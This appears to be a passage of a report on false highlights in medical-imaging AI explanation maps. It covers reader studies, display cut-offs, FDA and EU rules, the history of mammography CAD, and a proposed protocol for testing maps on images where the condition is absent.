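On healthy eyes, assistance greatly improved accuracy. In Sayres and colleagues' study, by contrast, readers given grades and a heatmap did worse than unassisted readers. The improvement came from the model's answer. When the boxes were added, correct readings fell from 101 to 98 out of 120, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.86). On eyes with mild disease, there were 14 more correct readings with the boxes, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.13).

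The boxes therefore did little measurable harm to readers' assessments of healthy eyes, but the test was weak. The researchers had told the readers that the software also drew boxes on healthy eyes it had misclassified, so the readers knew that some boxes would contain healthy tissue. Three of the six readers had co-written the paper and had marked lesions for the evaluation of the maps. The researchers' explanation also suggests that the software drew no boxes on healthy eyes it classified correctly. If so, only five of the 20 healthy eyes had a false highlight, and Djoumessi and colleagues give no separate result for the 30 readings of those eyes.

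They report that when the model was wrong, its assistance had no detectable effect on accuracy. This result covers 90 readings per task and includes both missed disease and false alarms. Readers also decided faster on these images with boxes than with the answer alone, so the boxes did not make them check the model's errors more carefully.

The built-in map does not correct the model's errors, but it makes them easier to inspect because each box shows evidence the model used. It suits early retinopathy, where the lesions are small. Djoumessi and colleagues warn that the explanations may be poor when the disease covers large parts of the retina, as it does in later stages.

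### Hiding the map below a cut-off

The simplest way to allow an empty result is to hide the map when the model's score is low, without changing the model. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a chest X-ray product from South Korea, shows a colour map and a score only when the score exceeds 15%, according to *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The version in that study covered nodules, consolidation and pneumothorax. Its network learned from labels for single pixels as well as whole images, and it produces the maps directly.

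As explained in the first chapter, hiding the map this way solves the query problem but leaves the highlights for false positives in place, such as the one on the chest drain. It also solves the display problem for patients the model correctly clears.

Another product, hChestXR, scores eight findings from 1 to 100 and marks a region only when the score is above 50. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) compared its results with CT scans of 920 emergency patients taken within four hours of the X-ray. The study shows how many false highlights this rule removes and how many it leaves.

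| | Absent, nothing marked | Absent, region marked | Present, region marked | Present, nothing marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 853 | 2 | 59 | 6 |
| Nodule or mass | 811 | 11 | 62 | 36 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 785 | 35 | 58 | 42 |
| All eight findings | 5,947 | 181 | 899 | 333 |

Of 6,128 pairs of an image and an absent condition, the displayed map marked a region in 181, a *false-response rate* of 3.0%. If the software had displayed a rescaled map for every finding, the rate could have been close to 100%. The 181 false highlights amount to about one for every five patients, and all had scores above 50.

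The cut-off also left 27% of the findings that were present unmarked. The AI had missed these anyway, but hiding their maps also removes the hint of missed disease that Chapagai and colleagues found in concentrated maps. Some of the 333 misses are not failures of the software, because CT reveals small nodules and thin layers of air that nobody could see on an X-ray, and Damar and Yaman counted a finding as present even when the CT report called it only possible.

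The patients in that study were ill enough to need a CT scan. Kim and colleagues studied 3,113 people who had a chest X-ray as part of a health check at one of three South Korean centres. The radiologists saw Lunit's results before completing their reports.

| | Map shown | No map |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reported normal | 343 | 2,427 |
| Radiologist reported a lung abnormality | 284 | 59 |

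The cut-off hid the map for 88% of the people with a normal report. Even so, more than half of the maps that appeared were on X-rays the radiologist called normal. Without CT scans, we can't tell how many of these were false highlights and how many marked something the radiologist had missed. In all 343 of these cases, the radiologist saw the map and still reported the X-ray as normal.

The software may sometimes influence what radiologists report. The share of abnormal reports rose from 8.7% to 11.0% after the centres adopted it, although the later group was three years younger on average. Most of the increase was in inactive lesions such as old scars. The software could have helped radiologists notice real scars or led them to report harmless shadows, and the comparison does not show which.

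Most of the 59 X-rays with a reported abnormality and no map showed inactive lesions. But at least 13 of the 90 people with a significant abnormality, such as a nodule or consolidation, also had no map, based on the published counts.

### Where to put the cut-off

Raising the cut-off would remove more false highlights, but it would also hide real disease. Kwak, Kim and colleagues (2024) illustrate the trade-off in *Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules*. They followed patients at a South Korean hospital in whom a later version of Lunit, also with a cut-off of 15%, had marked a nodule. Of the 512 who had a CT scan within three months, 146 had no nodule. In one of them, a 75-year-old man with a score of 38%, Lunit had marked a rib or the shadow of a blood vessel.

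| CT result | Patients | Mean nodule score |
|---|---|---|
| No nodule | 146 | 29.4 |
| Active lung infection | 114 | 28.1 |
| Old inflammation | 75 | 36.0 |
| Other nodule that needed follow-up | 141 | 34.5 |
| Lung cancer | 36 | 56.7 |

A cut-off high enough to hide most of the false nodules would also hide many real ones. It would hide a smaller share of the cancers, though scores varied widely in every group. Maps would often still appear for patients with infections, because their mean consolidation score was 57.2. The share of false nodules in the whole group may be higher than 28.5%, since patients who had a CT scan had higher scores than those who did not.

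The cut-offs are not comparable between products, either. According to *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening*, the manufacturers recommend 15 out of 100 for Lunit and 0.5 out of 1 for a competing product, qXR. Lunit's maker chose its cut-off because it gave a sensitivity of 95% in internal tests, so a patient with a score of 15 does not necessarily have a 15% chance of disease.

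An image without marks also does not mean that the X-ray is normal. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* notes that Lunit's software is not designed to identify normal X-rays. To test it for that purpose, the researchers had to calculate their own normality score by subtracting the highest abnormality score from 100. A hospital using hChestXR could not do the same, because it had no access to scores of 50 or below. In one of Damar and Yaman's patients, a 58-year-old man with a cough, the software marked no atelectasis, but the CT scan showed it. The doctor would have seen the same unmarked X-ray whether his score was 2 or 49.

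## Device rules on marking medical images

The manufacturers in the last chapter chose their own cut-offs for showing a mark. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews image-marking software before a company can sell it. FDA regulations distinguish programs that mark a place on the image from those that don't, but they set no limit on how often a program may mark a healthy patient's image.

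US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices only have to meet general controls, the basic requirements for all devices. Class II devices also have to meet special controls, which are requirements for that type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding review. The image software in this chapter is in class II. To sell it, a company must file a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), showing that the product is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

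### Triage software cannot show a location

Triage software alerts doctors to urgent scans. Section 892.2080 of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines it as software that does not mark, highlight or otherwise point to a specific place in the "original image". It also may not remove any scan from the reading queue.

The man from the first chapter still has a chest drain, although his lung has expanded again. A triage program that mistakes the drain for a pneumothorax can move his X-ray to the top of the list, but it can't highlight the drain in colour. The alert conveys the program's conclusion and may still bias the radiologist, who at least doesn't have to account for a red patch on the image.

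FDA's database entry for this product type rules out a coloured copy beside the scan, although the words "original image" might seem to allow one. The software may provide only triage and notification from its image analysis. The same entry describes effective triage in terms of an AUROC above 0.95. The regulations for software that marks images contain no comparable figure.

A company can bundle a triage program with one that marks images. FDA's guidance *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* still treats the two as separate devices, and it may apply to the marking program but not the triage program.

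### What a company has to prove about its marks

Section 892.2070 covers detection aids, which mark areas that may be abnormal but don't recommend a diagnosis. It lists four uses: detecting breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, and lung nodules and tooth decay on X-rays. Section 892.2090 covers software that both detects and diagnoses fractures, lesions or other specific findings. A program that reports a pneumothorax and shows where it is would fall under this section.

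| | Triage (892.2080) | Detection (892.2070) | Detection and diagnosis (892.2090) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May mark a location | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main benefit to prove | Effective triage, such as faster review | Better reader performance | Better reader performance |
| Test of location accuracy | Not applicable | Not specified | Required |
| Instructions on interpreting the output | Not specified | Not specified | Required |
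| Numerical limit on false marks | Not applicable | None | None |

The eCFR requires companies to measure performance with "appropriate" measures of diagnostic accuracy, such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive value. It sets no minimum for any of them and doesn't specify whether to count false positives per patient or per mark. A per-patient count records one false positive for a healthy person, whether that person has one false mark or six.

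The location test in section 892.2090 seems the natural way to catch false highlights, but the regulation doesn't define the test. A company could, for instance, measure overlap with an expert's outline, which is only possible for patients who have the disease. FDA's reviewers could also ask for a count of marks on healthy patients' images, but the regulation doesn't mention one.

The requirement that readers perform better is stronger protection, because false marks that mislead readers should show up as false alarms. How strong it is depends on how the company weighs those false alarms against the extra disease found. Suppose radiologists read 400 X-rays, half from patients with the disease. With the software, they find 20 more of the 200 diseased patients and wrongly report disease in 10 more of the 200 healthy ones, a net gain of 10 correct readings. At the same rates, in a screening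 programme of 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease, the software would find 10 more cases and cause 495 more false alarms.

The section on detection and diagnosis software requires test patients to be representative of the typical population, and companies may add extra cases only to get enough patients from important subgroups. Section 892.2070 does not state this, although it is the section that covers mammography. Both sections define some of the subgroups by confounders, which are features that can mislead the software. A chest drain is an obvious confounder for pneumothorax. A company that follows the regulation closely should therefore have results for patients with a drain and no pneumothorax, but some companies may interpret the requirement differently.

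### A map labelled "explanation"

None of these sections mentions explanation maps or heatmaps, so whether the same tests apply depends on what the manufacturer intends the map to do. Section 892.2070 covers software "intended to identify, mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct the clinicians' attention" to areas that may reveal abnormalities. A red patch on one lung directs attention there, so calling the map an explanation shouldn't exempt the software.

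A manufacturer could reply that its map shows how the model reached a score, not where an abnormality may be. This correctly describes the method, since a map can be faithful to the model without locating disease well, but it poorly describes how a busy radiologist uses the map. A harder case is a product that draws a box around the suspected disease and offers an optional heatmap. The company could treat only the box as its "localization output" and test only the box's location. The wording of section 892.2090 doesn't settle whether the heatmap needs a test too.

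The label makes no difference for triage software, because its definition excludes highlighting for any purpose. A company also can't escape device regulation by calling its program decision support. US law exempts some software that gives doctors recommendations, but one condition is that the software does not analyse medical images, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, and Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the new version drops a discussion of automation bias. The change matters mostly for programs that work from text and measurements, since image software can't use the exemption.

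### Twenty years of marks on mammograms

Long before explanation maps, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that put marks on mammograms. The FDA approved it in 1998. In 2001, radiologists used CAD to read fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, then raised its payments for CAD, and by 2008 the share among Medicare patients was 74%.

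In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the detection software put at least one mark on 73 of 89 mammograms from women without cancer (82%). Nineteen radiologists read those mammograms and 31 others from women whose cancer had emerged after a negative screening. With the marks, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without them. They also recalled women without cancer for further tests in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%, and all 19 recalled more women overall.

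Results from everyday practice were less favourable. Seven US facilities introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002, when mammograms were mostly on film. Their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and their biopsies from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, while the number of cancers found hardly changed.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. The table lists its results under those of the seven facilities.

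| | Cancers found per 1,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facilities, before CAD | 4.15 | 80.4% | 90.2% |
| Seven facilities, with CAD | 4.20 | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues, without CAD | 4.1 | 87.3% | 91.4% |
| Lehman and colleagues, with CAD | 4.1 | 85.3% | 91.6% |

The fall in specificity at the seven facilities was statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity was not. In the later data, CAD made no difference to false alarms and brought no benefit. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised sensitivity by a fifth, the most optimistic view, it would make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found, or two to four per woman. Since specificity stayed above 91%, the radiologists must have dismissed nearly all of these marks.

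Radiologists may have learned to ignore the marks by then, but the evidence for this is weak. Leaving out the first three months of CAD at each of the seven facilities barely changed the results, and leaving out each radiologist's first year in the later data also had little effect. Digital images or newer software could also explain the difference, and neither comparison was randomised.

Ignoring marks can also cause harm. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup analysis. Earlier research had found that readers were more likely to overlook a visible cancer if the software had not marked it.

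The early studies that supported CAD mainly measured how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. A similar test would also miss the problem of false highlights in explanation maps. The comparison is inexact because CAD only prompted the radiologist to look again, whereas an explanation map usually accompanies a score for the whole image. A low score could help the radiologist dismiss a false highlight, while a high score could make it more convincing.

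Newer software can still make false marks. *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms* (Mayo, Kent and colleagues, 2019) compared an AI-based program with conventional CAD on 250 mammograms, and the AI made fewer false marks. But in *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma*, 88% of mammograms had at least one false mark, and the average was 3.9. All 124 patients in that study had cancer, so these figures are not the rate for healthy women. The odds of a false mark were about seven times higher for women with extremely dense breasts, which suggests that an average could hide large differences between patients.

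### Before and after the sale

CAD was a class III device until 2020, when FDA moved it to class II. One commenter asked FDA to require companies, where necessary, to collect data after the sale to check that the software performed acceptably in clinical use. FDA refused in *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), explaining that it had regulated these devices for nearly 20 years without requiring such studies and had received no reports of problems with them in the previous ten years.

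The lack of reports is weak evidence about false marks. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman because of a mark has no malfunction to report, since the software did what its makers designed it to do. Researchers had to compare hundreds of thousands of mammograms to measure the effect on recalls, and they had published those comparisons before FDA made its decision. The agency kept its general power to order surveillance of class II devices under certain conditions.

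FDA has since denied a petition, received in October 2025, to exempt some radiology AI from premarket notification, the review before sale. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the petition came from Harrison.ai and that FDA also refused to treat detection, diagnosis and combined software as interchangeable. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the agency's letter of April 1, 2026 gave the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale among its reasons. Those limits make the tests before sale more important. If a company doesn't count false highlights in those tests, no special control requires anyone to count them after sale.

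More detailed guidance has been slow to arrive. In January 2025, FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which recommends what companies should submit and how they should manage AI software over its lifetime. FDA's website still marked it as a draft, "Not for implementation", in July 2026. Even a final version would not be binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

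Vision-language models pose a further problem, because a company can't test a map for every phrase a doctor might type. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes FDA's proposal for a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of physicians, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. The assessment could include questions about diseases that the image doesn't show, but the discussion paper sets no requirements. The public can comment until October 19.

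### Transparency and oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act instead sets general duties for all "high-risk" AI. This category includes medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, such as most diagnostic imaging software. The duties do not apply to medical devices yet.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. For an explanation map, this should mean telling the radiologist which condition the map is for and what the colours measure. If the software rescales each map separately, the instructions would also need a warning that colours aren't comparable between patients.

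Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output when necessary. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid, so a company might present its explanation map as a way to meet the requirement. The company would need evidence for that claim, because in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps that highlighted bone did not reliably stop clinicians from accepting a false diagnosis of pneumonia.

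Neither article sets a limit on false highlights. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which companies must declare in the instructions, but it does not specify that level or require a separate one for explanation maps.

### Regulating the map separately from the verdict

The case for a separate rule is that accuracy figures for the model's verdict don't count false highlights on patients it correctly cleared, such as the 819 in the first chapter's example. A company could also change the colour scale in an update and produce many more false highlights without changing the model's sensitivity or specificity. The FDA already accepts part of this argument, since it puts software that may show a location in a different category from software that may only send an alert.

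One argument against a separate rule for the map is that wrong decisions harm patients, and doctors decide after seeing the verdict and the map together. A reader study of the whole product measures those decisions directly. The experiments with wrong AI results also suggest that the false verdict causes most of the harm, so a rule on the map might add cost and prevent few errors. If companies met a strict limit by raising their cut-offs, the software would leave more real disease unmarked. Some companies might remove the map altogether, which would remove the chance to notice that a model relies on chest drains.

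These objections apply more strongly to limiting false highlights than to counting them. Nobody knows how many false highlights it takes to change a diagnosis, so any maximum FDA set now would be arbitrary. Counting them would take little extra work, because companies already run their software on patients without the disease to calculate specificity. They would only have to record whether the display marked anything. A hospital choosing between two products with the same specificity could then compare how often each one produces false highlights.

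## What a reliability test for absent conditions would require

Before a company can count false highlights, it has to decide which images to test and what qualifies as a highlight. Earlier research offers few examples to copy. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) covers 102 works that applied or proposed explanation methods for medical images. Only 5% of them used both computed measures and physicians to evaluate the explanations, and at least half used neither.

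There seems to be no published protocol for absent conditions, but two sets of recommendations cover some of the steps. *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes five criteria. An explanation should be understandable to clinicians, relevant to their decisions, and accurate about how the model reached its output. It should look plausible when the model is right and implausible when the model is wrong, and the software should produce it quickly enough. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) makes recommendations for AI that analyses microscope slides of tissue.

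The table sets out a possible protocol. Steps marked "inferred" follow from the cases in the earlier chapters, and no published standard supports them.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. State what the map claims to show | Partly published: Jin and colleagues require that clinicians understand it |
| 2. Test the picture on the screen as well as the raw values | Inferred |
| 3. Include healthy images, images with a different disease, and blank or unrelated images | Inferred; Miah and colleagues used blank and unrelated images to test answers |
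| 4. Fix the marking threshold beforehand | Inferred |
| 5. Report false-response rates separately for correct negatives and false positives | Inferred |
| 6. Alter the marked region and see whether the score changes | Published: Jin and colleagues, Innani and colleagues |
| 7. Run a reader study with separate results for absent-condition images | Partly published: US rules require a reader benefit, but not these separate results |

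### Stating the claim

The manufacturer should print the name of the condition, its score, and a statement of what the red area means beside the map. That statement should be either a claim about the patient, such as "the red area may contain a pneumothorax", or a claim about the model, such as "the red area raised the pneumothorax score".

The manufacturer should also check how clinicians understand the wording. Jin and colleagues showed 30 neurosurgeons heatmaps from a model that grades brain tumours. The surgeons understood that the colours marked regions important to the prediction but were puzzled about why those regions mattered, even when the regions matched their expectations. A survey could ask clinicians what a red patch means beside the word "absent". If many take it as a sign of disease, the manufacturer should test the map as a claim about the patient, whatever the label says.

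### Testing the picture on the screen

*When Explanations Lie* (Kirscher, 2026), a tutorial on testing explanation maps, recommends unscaled maps or a shared scale for quantitative comparisons. This is good advice for comparing mapping methods, but a test using only unscaled maps would miss the false highlights that the display creates.

The test needs the picture that the radiologist sees, at the product's default settings, because a test of raw values can miss a highlight. In the four-cell example, the healthy CT scan had contributions of -3, 0.1, -4 and 0.1. A tester who counted only raw values above 3 would find no highlight, although rescaling had turned half the map red. The tester could instead take screenshots with the overlay on and off, and count a mark if a connected area of at least a set size changes colour by more than a set amount. For a CT scan, the tester would have to check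 every slice and count the scan as marked if any slice has a mark.

The raw values are still worth recording because they help locate the fault. The fault is probably in the colour scale if a red patch has a raw value of 0.1, and in the model if the value is 6.

### Choosing the images

The test needs several kinds of image, because a display can stay blank on a normal chest and still fail on a more difficult one. For a pneumothorax map, the set could include:

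| Image | What a mark would indicate |
|---|---|
| Healthy chest | The display or the model finds something in normal anatomy |
| Pneumonia or a tumour, no pneumothorax | The map may be marking real disease under the wrong name |
| Chest drain, lung expanded again | The model may be using the drain as a sign of pneumothorax |
| Black rectangle or unrelated photograph | The software draws a map even when the image cannot answer the question |

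The drain needs its own row because an average over all patients could hide its effect. If 2% of patients without a pneumothorax have a drain and the software marks every one of them, they add only 2 percentage points to the overall rate.

The tester should also report results for blank and unrelated images separately, because including them can make a product look better than it is. Suppose the software marks 30 of 300 X-rays without the condition, a rate of 10%. If the tester adds 300 black rectangles and the software marks none of them, the overall rate falls to 5%, but the rate for patients without the condition is still 10%.

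The absent-condition images need a reliable reference standard, such as a CT scan or the agreement of several experts. Suppose 2% of the "absent" images do show the condition and the software correctly marks 90% of those. These correct marks would be counted as false responses, adding 1.8 percentage points to the measured false-response rate. A company could not then show that its true rate is below 1%, even if its software never marked a condition that was truly absent.

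Images that do show the condition belong in the test too. Otherwise, a program that never marks anything would get a perfect result.

### Fixing the threshold

The count depends on the product's cut-off for displaying a region and the tester's rule for what qualifies as a visible mark. Both thresholds should be the same for every patient, and the tester should choose them using images that are not part of the test.

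In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) compared maps with outlined objects in photographs by counting every pixel above half of each map's own maximum. The threshold is 3 for a map with a maximum of 6, and 0.05 for a map with a maximum of 0.1. This common rule can go wrong for absent conditions because it finds a region in every map that has a positive value, so it can't test whether a map is effectively blank.

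Before the test, the company should also set the smallest area that counts, the list of conditions and the software version. If it tried ten combinations and published the one with the lowest rate, some of the apparent success would be luck. A hospital that changes a product's cut-offs would need to repeat the count on its own patients.

### Separating two groups of patients

An overall false-response rate can hide which patients see the false highlights. In the first chapter's example, 910 patients had no pneumothorax. The model correctly cleared 819 of them and wrongly reported the condition in 91. Two invented products that use this model could have the same overall rate:

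| | Marked among 819 correct negatives | Marked among 91 false positives | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 0 (0%) | 91 (100%) | 10% |
| Product B | 20 (2.4%) | 71 (78%) | 10% |

Product A hides the map whenever the output is "absent", so its rate of false highlights can fall only if the model makes fewer errors or the display also hides some maps for positive outputs. Product B shows a red patch on the images of 20 healthy patients for whom its output is "absent", which a change to the display could prevent. It also reports a pneumothorax in 20 other healthy patients without marking anything, so the radiologist gets a false positive with no location to check.

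The separate rates also make it easier to judge the display apart from the model. If a company cut the model's false positives from 91 to 50, product A's overall rate would fall from 10% to 5.5% without any change to the display.

### Many questions about one patient

A low rate for a single condition can still mean that many healthy patients get at least one false highlight. If the false-response rate is 5% for each of 14 conditions and the responses are independent, the share of healthy images with at least one mark is

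$$1 - 0.95^{14} = 0.51$$

so the software marks 51% of healthy images. To keep that share at 5%, the rate for each condition would have to be about 0.37%.

The false responses will rarely be independent. The same rib might trigger the maps for a nodule, a fracture and a mass. If all 14 false responses always occurred on the same images, only 5% of healthy images would be marked, but each would have 14 marks. If they never occurred together, 70% would have one mark each. The company can count both the rate per condition and the share of healthy images with any mark, so that it doesn't have to guess how much the responses overlap.

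### How many marked patients are ill

A doctor who sees a mark wants to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. This depends on the disease's prevalence as well as on the software. Suppose 2% of 10,000 patients have the disease, and the display marks the images of 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
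| Not marked | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 (15.5%) of the 1,160 marked patients are ill. Lowering the false-response rate from 10% to 1% would reduce the false marks from 980 to 98 and raise the share of marked patients who are ill to 65%.

Researchers often test software on a set in which half the patients have the disease. With the original rates, 90% of the marked patients in such a set would be ill, which could make a hospital far too confident in the marks. The company should therefore publish both rates, and the hospital should use its own prevalence to recalculate the percentage of marked patients who are ill.

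### What zero marks can prove

Suppose a tester finds no false response in 300 independent absent-condition images. The true rate may still be above zero. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no false response would be $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} = 0.0099$$

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. A single false response would raise this limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 images without a false response.

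The calculation requires independent images. Three hundred X-rays from 50 patients provide less information than 300 from different patients, because the same old scar could appear in all six X-rays of one patient. Fourteen maps of the same X-ray also don't count as 14 independent images.

The test needs enough correct negatives and enough false positives. A model with a specificity of 90% has to process about 3,000 images without the condition to produce 300 false positives. Jin and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with their own test, which needs enough wrong predictions and is therefore hard to run on a very accurate model with a small test set.

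### Altering the marked region

The earlier steps only count marks. Testing directly whether a marked region affected the model requires altering that region and running the model again. Jin and colleagues did this with 16 mapping methods, removing parts of each image in the map's order of importance and recording how fast the model's performance fell. As a control, they repeated the removal with each map's values randomly shuffled. On brain scans, removing the regions that some methods ranked highest made performance fall much faster than in the control, but on knee scans, none of the methods they tried did appreciably better than its shuffled map.

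Their version uses accuracy or a similar measure, which would be a poor choice for absent conditions. If the model has correctly ruled out a condition, removing a region that slightly raised the condition's score only lowers that score, so the answer stays correct and accuracy doesn't change. The tester should instead measure the score for the queried condition before the software converts it to a probability.

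The invented example below compares the drain patient with a healthy patient. For each patient, the tester replaces the marked region with something that looks like the surrounding tissue, then does the same to an unmarked region of equal size. The probability of pneumothorax is in brackets.

| | Original score | Marked region altered | Other region altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, no pneumothorax | 1.45 (81%) | -2.00 (12%) | 1.40 (80%) |
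| Healthy chest | -3.18 (4%) | -3.23 (4%) | -3.22 (4%) |

Altering the drain changes the model's output, so the map correctly showed what the model relied on, and the developers have to retrain the model. On the healthy chest, altering the red patch has about as little effect as altering any other part of the image. The patch is red either because of the colour scale or because the software drew a map for a condition it had classified as absent. Using a fixed colour scale or hiding the map would remove the patch.

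If the score is high and altering the marked region doesn't lower it, the map may have missed what the model used, or the model may have had enough evidence elsewhere. Altering several regions together can help distinguish between these explanations.

How the tester replaces the region also matters. Innani and colleagues recommend blurring it, filling it with neighbouring tissue or varying its colour. They advise against black or single-colour patches, which can change the model's output simply because they don't look like tissue. On an X-ray, a black patch could resemble the dark area of air in a pneumothorax.

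This step can take much less time than making the map. On the computers that Jin and colleagues used, Grad-CAM took 0.7 seconds per brain scan, while a method that covers one region after another took almost half an hour. At those speeds, mapping 14 conditions on 300 scans would take 49 minutes with Grad-CAM and 83 days with the other method. A tester who already has the product's map needs only a few extra runs for each marked image.

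### A reader study for the missing cases

*Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI* describes a 2026 framework from the *American Journal of Roentgenology* that puts technical robustness before matching explanations to the clinical task and adapting them to users. In a test for absent conditions, checking robustness first saves money because a reader study is expensive and its results may no longer apply if the developers later change the colour scale.

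The study should show absent-condition images under at least these conditions:

| | Model correctly reports "absent" | Model wrongly reports "present" |
|---|---|---|
| Output alone | Errors without a false highlight | Errors caused partly by the verdict |
| Output and map | Any harm from the highlight beside a correct verdict | Any further harm or benefit from the map |

One group of readers should see one version of an image and another group the other, or the same readers should see both in random order with a long break between them. In the map condition, the map should be visible from the start so that readers don't commit to a diagnosis before seeing it. Some images should show the disease, so that readers can't do well by answering "absent" every time.

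The left column needs many more readings than the 60 in Wollek and colleagues' study. Suppose readers wrongly diagnose a pneumothorax in 5% of readings without the map and in 10% with it. If the readings are independent, a study needs about 435 with the map and 435 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. A real study would need more, because each reader sees many images and each image has several readers.

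When the condition is absent, the company should report the share of readings with any false diagnosis, including those below the threshold for treatment. A healthy eye graded "mild", for example, would then count as an error. The company should also report missed disease, in case readers learn to ignore the map.

### What existing tests would miss

Jin and colleagues come closest to testing the map's value to clinicians. Their fourth criterion is that an implausible map should signal a wrong prediction. To test this, they calculated the share of each map that fell inside a region marked by an expert and compared the shares for right and wrong predictions. The shares overlapped so much that a reader could not have used them to identify errors. Jin and colleagues conclude that none of the 16 methods is suitable for clinical use.

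But a map could meet this criterion and still produce false highlights. The model's task on brain scans was to grade tumours, so every brain scan in the test had one. Some knee scans showed an intact meniscus, the pad of cartilage that the model checked for tears. The expert boxes enclosed the whole meniscus whether or not it was torn, so a red patch on healthy cartilage could get the top score for plausibility.

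In the class-sensitivity test, Li, Bai and colleagues compared the map for the highest-scoring class with the map for the lowest-scoring class, which is probably absent from the image. A good method should produce different maps for the two classes, with a correlation near or below zero.

| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.516 |
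| Grad-CAM | 0.013 |
| Covering one region at a time | -0.099 |
| RISE (covering random regions) | -0.239 |

Guided backpropagation fails badly because it mostly traces edges and produces nearly the same map for every class. But a method can get a good result by putting a false highlight in a different place. Li, Bai and colleagues observe that for the two methods with negative correlations, the maps for the most likely and least likely classes highlighted complementary regions. On a chest X-ray, a pneumonia map could mark the infected lung and a fracture map could mark a healthy rib, and the pair would pass. Li, Bai and colleagues describe a low correlation as necessary for a good method but not sufficient.

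They also tested for false positives by pasting objects into photographs of scenes. A model that identifies the scene shouldn't rely on the object, so its map shouldn't highlight the object. "False positive" here means a highlight on something irrelevant, not on something absent, but developers could adapt the test by digitally adding a chest drain to healthy X-rays and counting how many are then marked for pneumothorax.

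*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) uses mosaics of four photographs. Two show the queried class, such as sports cars, and two show other classes. If a map puts 80 units of positive attribution on the sports cars and 20 on the other pictures, its precision is 80%. Some methods also produce negative attribution. If the other pictures receive 60 units of it, the false-positive rate is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%.

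This rate is a share of attribution rather than of images, and every mosaic contains the queried class, so it is not a false-response rate. The test shows whether a map highlights the right picture more than the others, but not what it highlights when none of the four pictures is right. Querying pneumothorax on a mosaic of four chest X-rays without one would be closer to the clinical question, although radiologists don't read X-rays as mosaics.

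Several of these scores are also undefined for a blank map, which is the best possible result for an absent condition. The correlation in the class-sensitivity test divides by how much each map varies, and the mosaic precision and the plausibility score divide by the total attribution. Both quantities are zero for a blank map.

Innani and colleagues distinguish *causal validity*, meaning that altering the highlighted region changes the prediction, from *causability*, meaning that the explanation helps a pathologist reach a clinically useful understanding. The drain map has only the first property. They also want evidence that the model responds to recognisable features, such as dead tissue, and that explanations stay consistent across hospitals and scanners. For high-risk uses, they recommend requiring several methods and tests at more than one hospital.

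A map could pass all of these tests on slides that contain cancer without showing what it does on slides that don't. The researchers recommend reporting at least two kinds of map and treat agreement between them as stronger evidence. But on a healthy slide, both maps may highlight a harmless fold in the tissue because the model has learned to rely on it. The tests would show that the fold affects the model, but finding out how many patients get such a highlight would require a separate count on cancer-free slides.

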